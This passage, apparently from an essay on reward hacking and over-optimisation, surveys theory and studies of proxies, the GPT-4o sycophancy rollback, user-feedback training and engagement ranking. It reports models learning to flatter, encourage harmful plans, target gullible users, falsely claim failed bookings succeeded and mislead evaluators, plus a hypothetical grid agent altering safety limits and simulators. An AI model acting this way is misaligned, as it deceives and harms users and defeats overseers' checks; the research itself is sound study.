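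Dependence between the error and the true value can do this even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from the paper, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Scores are exact for very good and very bad answers, but answers with a value between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score at least 1 have an average true value of about 0.74. For answers that score at least 4, the average falls to 0.32, because nearly all of them are middling answers with lucky scores. The paper gives the limit for very high thresholds as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range, which is still far from the unlimited growth that independent errors would allow. If the large errors fell only on below-average answers, as with the toy assistant's confident wrong answer, strong selection would leave the average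 true value lower than it was at the start.

### The geometry of the decline

Selecting from a pool of answers is a simple case. Many systems instead make a sequence of decisions in an environment. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the shape of the set of possible policies to explain why performance on the true objective rises and then falls in these systems as the proxy is optimised.

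A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, because frequencies can't be negative. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's measures how far the two disagree.

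A walker wants to get as far north as possible inside a walled field, but follows a compass that points 60 degrees too far east. In the open, each metre walked takes the walker half a metre north. The walker then meets a wall that runs 30 degrees south of due east. Each metre walked along the wall still gains half a metre in the compass direction but loses half a metre of northward progress, so the walker is furthest north on first reaching the wall.

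If the compass had been off by only 20 degrees, the walker would have slid the other way along the same wall and continued north. A smaller angle between proxy and true reward therefore makes a decline less likely, but doesn't rule it out. As optimisation continues, the path meets more walls and changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path the proxy gain per unit of movement shrinks, so the path hits later walls more nearly head-on. A turn there is more likely to lead away from the true goal.

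The geometry guarantees an initial rise if the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting policy lies inside the solid. The explanation of what happens after that assumes that training takes roughly the steepest path, which the researchers expect of most algorithms but don't prove. Given an upper limit on the angle, they also derive a rule for when to stop training, which is one of several ways to limit optimisation.

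To see how common the decline is, the researchers built small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward fell from its best value in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, each a combination of environment, proxy and settings. That percentage depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it can't serve as an estimate for deployed systems. The experiments do show that the decline is common even without a reward model, human judge or unfamiliar data, although it did not occur in most of them.

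### Why harmless proxies are so rare

The same picture explains why almost every proxy is hackable, as Skalse and colleagues proved. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Suppose the compass points one degree east of north. A step half a degree south of due east gains a little in the compass direction but loses a little ground to the north. Such a step exists for any error, however small, as long as the walker can move in every direction.

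The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state. If the set of allowed policies contains some policy together with all slight variations of it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the allowed policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all of them. This remains true when only policies that score well on the proxy are allowed.

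The condition is so strict because it must also hold when the robot chooses at random. The cleaning robot's reward for the attic and the bedroom was unhackable when the robot had to decide definitely which rooms to clean, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 60%, earns 0.6 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.6. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 50% and the kitchen for certain earns only 0.5 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.5.

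If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but a simplification that seems harmless may not be one of them. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives all three rooms equal value. The proxy then never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

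Skalse and colleagues leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

### What the proxy leaves out

The robot's reward could omit the kitchen without harm because cleaning the other rooms took nothing away from the kitchen. Omissions become dangerous when what the proxy counts competes for resources with what it ignores. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed proxies that depend on only some of the attributes people care about in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). According to Skalse and colleagues' summary of the result, optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low if each further unit of an attribute adds less value than the one before and requires giving up more of the other attributes.

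In a simplified example, a caretaker has 100 hours a month for cleaning and repairs, and the true value of the work is log(hours of cleaning) + log(hours of repairs). The employer's proxy counts only cleaning. If the caretaker starts with 20 hours of cleaning, the true value is 7.4. More cleaning raises it at first, to a peak of 7.8 with an even split. It then falls to 6.8 at 90 hours of cleaning, 4.6 at 99 hours, and 0 when only 36 seconds are left for repairs. It keeps falling without limit as repair time approaches zero, because each extra minute of cleaning is worth almost nothing while the last minutes of repairs are worth a great deal.

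The unlimited loss comes from assuming that a total lack of repairs is infinitely bad. If true value could fall only so far, the same trade-off would still make it peak and then decline, but the damage would be finite. The result gives a reason why a proxy's errors might depend on true value, which is that the proxy gains by reducing whatever it omits.

### From decline to catastrophe

Optimising a proxy can leave the true outcome worse than it was at the start without being disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when it would be disastrous. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find it, but they also leave the agent free to choose any strategy.

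One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. A capable agent could increase its reward by loosening the limits and altering the simulator, at the risk of a severe blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do as much damage, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

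Marklund and colleagues compare two uninformed baselines. The first is the expected performance of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the expected performance of a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want. They consider the second far worse, set a safety threshold between the two, and count any expected performance below it as catastrophic.

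Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain if an agent that maximises it perfectly is to stay above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1/p) · [v log(v/ε) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

The logarithms are to base 2, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The safety threshold is v, and ε is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these probabilities.

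The expression in square brackets reflects how hard it is to point to a single acceptable outcome when almost all outcomes are worthless. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the proxy must in effect list about a million acceptable outcomes so that the best available one is still safe.

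Marklund and colleagues argue that the total is prohibitive, because describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries. These are informal estimates, not part of the theorem. With v = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the formula requires 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is no obstacle to a modern developer. The bound becomes astronomically large only if ε is also astronomically small.

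A stronger assumption is that the true reward of each outcome is independent of every other, so that nobody can learn about one outcome from another. Reward models are useful because they do generalise from some outcomes to others. The paper relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, and argues that the factor 1/p may stay just as large, but only for a special case, leaving a fuller treatment to later work. The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of a proxy fixed in advance. The abstract describes the results as applying to any objective from modern industrial development, but the conclusion is more careful. It notes that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, and that the frozen system does not explicitly optimise such an objective once in use.

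Another theorem in the paper shows that limited optimisation can help. However few bits the proxy contains, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give a better expected result than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. Together with the main theorem, this implies that the expected result first rises above its starting level and then falls far below it as the pressure increases. A designer can't work out from the theorem which proxy to use or how much pressure to apply.

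The result depends heavily on how we define catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes a scale between two reference points. The upper point is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The lower point is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, such as one where a random arrangement of blocks replaces a city in Minecraft. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the upper point, and performance becomes more catastrophic as it approaches the lower one. In the paper's small grid example, the upper value is about 7.8 and the lower is 0, so a result of 3.9 would undo half of the benefit. The paper argues for this measure of harm but does not show that any kind of training leads to such harm.

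### Whether practical systems get that far

One can reasonably argue that practical proxies never reach the worst of these regimes. The theorems describe perfect maximisers, unlimited thresholds or policies that are only shown to exist, whereas real training is imperfect and developers can stop it. Some of the laboratory runs ended before any decline was visible. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined showed no clear sign of heavy tails. Marklund and colleagues themselves say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually resolve them by changing the objective.

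Deliberately flawed proxies don't always cause harm. In a 2022 study cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues built such proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

This argument is much stronger against predictions of catastrophe than against predictions of ordinary decline. Laboratory training has already produced declines in both gold scores and human judgements. None of those experiments produced losses close to those in the catastrophe theorems, which would require a far more capable agent with much more influence over its surroundings.

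Patching flaws one at a time also requires developers to notice them while they are still small. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments, including Pan and colleagues' own, in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed as optimisation continued. Even if a proxy has worked well so far, there may be little warning before a more capable system finds a way to exploit it.

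## Optimising for people's approval

When the proxy is people's approval, a system can raise its score by answering better or by influencing the rater, because an answer can change what the rater believes about the question. An answer can't influence a fixed gold model in this way. The best-known form of influence is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

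### Two ways to earn a good rating

People rate what they can judge at the time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why users' ratings can mislead. People tend to like answers that support their views, the harm from bad advice may come long after they rate it, and they can't see everything a system does, such as whether it really made a booking. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, whether they were rated highly for being good or for being pleasing.

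Influence over raters matters more once the easy improvements have run out. A poorly trained assistant makes many mistakes that anyone can spot, and removing them raises both ratings and quality. If raters can't see the mistakes that remain, correcting them doesn't raise ratings, but a more confident or flattering answer still may.

In a made-up example, half of a model's answers are honest and get a rating of 1, 45% flatter the user clumsily and get 0, and 5% flatter the user skilfully and get 2. Training with a KL penalty weights each answer by e^(rating/β), as in the derivation of DPO, so a smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

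| β | Average rating | Honest answers | Clumsy flattery | Skilful flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 44% | 3% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1.94 | 6% | 0% | 94% |

Light training mostly removes clumsy flattery, and honest answers become more common. Once the clumsy flattery is nearly gone, the rating can rise further only if skilful flattery replaces honest answers. The average rating keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the change. Flattering answers start with a much lower average rating than honest ones (0.2 against 1), which shows that raters' preference for honesty on average doesn't prevent this change under strong optimisation.

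A reward model fitted to such ratings inherits their weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that exploiting these weaknesses is more harmful than exploiting a reward model alone. Anyone could see that the over-optimised summary of the would-be gymnast's post was bad, but an answer that exploits the raters' blind spots looks good to the people who check it as well as to the reward model.

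### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy,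 because such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The update then went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured it either. OpenAI decided to launch the model despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users.

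The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test gave no warning partly because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. If users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will score well in both training and the test. The testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on a prepared list of questions, and OpenAI now considers overruling them a mistake.

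OpenAI blames a combination of changes and calls this an early assessment. It published no ablation (a set of training runs that each leave out one change), so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, emphasised that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The case shows that a model can gain users' approval while moving away from what its developer wants. The account compares only the versions before and after the update, so it doesn't show whether the model would have improved before getting worse as the weight on user ratings increased. A small weight might have improved it, or any weight might have made it worse. OpenAI had also changed the mix of rewards, which differs from optimising the same reward more strongly.

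### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of user feedback by training a model directly on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked with users played by a language model, which rated the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An algorithm called KTO then made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

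The simulated users came in four situations, and the model learned a different way to please them in each.

- Some wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs or stealing. The model learned to encourage them.
- Some asked the model to book a trip, and the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- Some were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and were more satisfied later if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
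- Some asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The starting model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some cases of advice on risky choices, so it had little room for honest improvement. On these measures, its behaviour therefore declined from the start without first improving. The researchers had built the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so it was expected that such answers earned high rewards. It is more informative that a simple method found them, even though it could learn only from answers that a safety-trained model happened to produce.

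In a further experiment on the conversations about harmful plans, most users rewarded good advice, but a few, described in the background text as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when these few made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A model that can tell users apart earns the most approval by giving each group what that group rewards, so it can learn to encourage harm among the 2% even though the other 98% would disapprove. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harm would lose far more approval than it gained. Targeting also makes the harm hard to see in averages. Harmful answers would appear in only one conversation in fifty if the model gave them to every susceptible user and to nobody else. After this training, the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy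 and toxicity were no different from those of the original.

Two obvious remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

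Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27B parameters. All these models are now old, and the experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users, because the model can learn to target just them. That is plausible for people who can be flattered, but the size of the effect in a deployed product is still unknown.

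Information about the user can also make newer models more likely to agree inappropriately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The researchers did not train these models, so the experiment can't show whether user feedback had taught them to do this. The result is consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

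### Agreement in preference data

Most RLHF has relied on comparisons by paid raters. Williams and colleagues expect such raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer. The model can still learn what pleases raters on average.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested whether optimising for people's approval encourages models to agree with them. It first found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

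The researchers analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic published for training helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the rater preferred, and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52B reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

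Optimising against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training, which had learned partly from these comparisons. When they used it to select the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat these misattributions and to praise an argument more when the user liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

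A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. A model instructed to be sycophantic then generated 4,096 answers, and the reward model was used to select the highest-scoring one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected this way were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge selected them. Averaged over all the misconceptions, selection with the reward model did reduce sycophancy, though by much less than selection with the perfect judge, so this is not over-optimisation in the strict sense.

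Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) re-examined human preference data with a stricter definition, under which agreement is sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction or resistance. They graded answers in Anthropic's comparisons and two other collections. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries.

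Much of this preference is harmless, because the gap was often largest when the user was right. For claims that deserved correction, the gap varied between collections. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether approval rewards sycophancy therefore depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

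Researchers also disagree about which training stage causes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes early evidence of sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, and a later attempt that failed to reproduce it in OpenAI's models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured SmolLM3, an open model with 3B parameters, at successive stages. The model validated the user in 18.9% of answers to open-ended questions after an intermediate stage, and in 80.9% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Preference training then lowered the rate slightly, to 75.6%. Imitation explains most of the rise in validation in this model, although a separate measure, how often it accepted the user's framing, rose slightly during preference training.

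Bhattacharjee and colleagues also directly tested the effect of training. They picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a 3B model with judges told either to emphasise these values or to suppress them. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The effect is small, and values chosen at random produced changes in both directions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the earlier evidence as observational and says it often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

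### Evaluators misled after RLHF

Agreeing with a rater is only one way to influence them. Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, even to people trying to find the errors.

They used two tasks. In one, a 7B model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a different 7B model wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model against two reward models, one fitted to judgements on the same kind of question-answering task and one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had noticed that people evaluating programs mostly rely on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the second model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

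Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF |
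|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

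In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that these results are weaker evidence than they looked that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, because the set-up was far from ordinary. They found that the published code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories.

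Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward with a newer model, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original training. When they went back to the shortened inputs, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original first author defended the missing stories by arguing that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

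The critique weakens the claim about standard RLHF more than the claim about the evaluators. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and nobody in this exchange has repeated the human study under corrected conditions. But the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and its reward model couldn't recognise one, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise the score. Once the model could earn the reward by answering correctly, training made it more accurate. The programming result is somewhat better supported. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged denser code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training.

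### What affirmation does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how sycophancy affects the people who receive it, which none of the experiments above did.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. For general requests for advice, the paper reports a difference of 48% from a human rate of 39%, which probably means 48 percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. The readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. When given statements about harmful acts, such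 as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a critical chatbot.

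| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism. Yet the affirmed participants rated the replies they received 9 to 15% higher in quality than the criticised participants did. They also trusted the system more and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use it again.

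If it is worse to leave people more certain and less willing to make amends, these ratings put two systems in the wrong order, in the terms of Skalse and colleagues. A developer who trained on them would push the model towards the worse behaviour. But the study doesn't show that training pressure made any model sycophantic. The researchers set up the affirming and critical chatbots themselves and tested the 11 commercial models only as released. They think optimisation for users' satisfaction has probably already shifted models towards appeasement, but their experiments did not test this.

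The study also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether affirmation made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. The researchers report that people often took neutral replies as affirming. All participants lived in the United States, and the study measured their intentions after a brief exposure, not what they later did.

### When users want support

Someone who describes a quarrel to an assistant may want comfort more than a verdict. If so, they are right to rate a kind answer highly, and a developer who trains the kindness away is replacing the user's goal with another. The preference data partly support this view, since raters often favoured agreement where it was right. The use of Reddit voters' judgments as the standard of comparison is also open to question, because those voters have their own norms, although Cheng and colleagues obtained similar results with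 other judges.

The participants' own descriptions count against this defence. Many called the affirming system "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they valued it partly as an independent opinion, when it had only echoed them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes an earlier test in which 11 models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts, so two people in the same quarrel could each be told they were right.

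Not all users like being agreed with. In comments quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users said they had stopped conversing with the system and used it only for practical tasks. One wrote that people begin to accept the flattery out of loneliness, which does not seem like a considered preference.

A system could in principle be kind about a user's feelings and frank about their conduct. Cheng and colleagues varied the warmth of replies separately from their content, and warmth made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But training a system to be warm may also change the content of its replies. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage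 points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 when the user had stated a belief.

It is hard to tell from these studies whether newer models are less sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with factual claims in 2023, Cheng and colleagues measured endorsement of users' actions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement that the facts did not warrant. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, results based on different definitions and judges are hard to compare directly. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, which gives developers a reason to reduce whatever those tests measure. But the 14 models in the 2026 study wrongly agreed more often once they had a profile of the user, and a test without personal details would miss this increase.

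## Optimising for people's attention

A thumbs-up records a user's judgement of an answer, but social media feeds and video recommenders rely mostly on behaviour, such as whether people click, reply or keep watching. Platforms collect this data constantly, whereas few users fill in surveys or press a button to reject a recommendation. However, behaviour doesn't always reflect people's judgement, since someone can spend an hour on a feed and afterwards wish they hadn't.

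### From predicted behaviour to a ranking

A platform trains models to predict how likely a given user is to respond to a given post in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Typically, the platform multiplies each probability P by a weight w and adds up the results:

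score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed. The models learn the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights. Leaked Facebook documents, summarised in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, show that a like earned 1 point, while in January 2018 a reshare earned 5 and a written comment 15 to 30.

Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reshare and a 1% chance of a comment. With 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 for a comment, it scores 0.375. A provocative political claim with chances of 5%, 2% and 4% scores 0.75, so it ranks above the photo despite having a quarter of the expected likes. (The probabilities are made up.) Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, the score is flawed because it counts a furious comment as much as a friendly one.

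Optimisation pressure comes partly from the number of posts available, since choosing ten posts out of thousands works much like best-of-n sampling. The pressure grows as the predictions improve. Platforms also A/B test new ranking algorithms and can keep the versions that hold users longest.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Revealed preference is the assumption in economics that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates its weakness with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants a refill, but the guest would rather have the bowl out of reach.

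In the paper's model, a user views items one after another and has two selves. The reflective self gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Viewing an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, it makes the user go on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content.

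The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no value and still cost W each. Therefore:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

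For example, let W = 1 and q = 0.8, and suppose moreish content is also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v = 1.2 + 0.8p.

| Moreishness (p) | Value per item (v) | Average session (items) | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 5.3 | 1.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 6.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.84 | 9.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 1.88 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

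The user is best off at p = 0.5, but sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.81, where the user gains nothing overall from a visit. Just beyond that point, the user quits. A platform that tracked only session length would see sessions steadily lengthen and then suddenly lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for content of this kind, the longest sessions always leave the user with no net benefit.

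If v stays at 1.2 however moreish the items are, the user's benefit falls from the start, reaching 0.67 at p = 0.25 and zero at p = 0.5. If the platform raises v and q while p stays at zero, engagement and benefit rise together. Sessions get longer at first in all these cases, so the platform can't tell from session length alone which case it is in. The platform in the model cares only about its users' welfare, so the problem would remain even without advertising revenue.

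The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is as much a philosophical choice as a psychological one. It also assumes that users can accurately estimate how much a visit will benefit them, so their net benefit never falls below zero. People who underestimate how impulsively they will act could keep visiting even though it leaves them worse off.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

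Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timelines. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

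| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. Users valued its tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological timeline, which fits a shortfall, but they valued its political tweets less. The audit compared only two timelines, so it can't show whether the political tweets got worse from the start or only after a peak. Years of ranking had also influenced the chronological timeline by affecting whom people followed and what they wrote.

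The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked timeline, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked timeline. Asking people what they want gives a different proxy from watching what they do, but it can still favour one-sided content. This is weak evidence about what a whole platform would show if it ranked posts this way, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half had already been selected for engagement.

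### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

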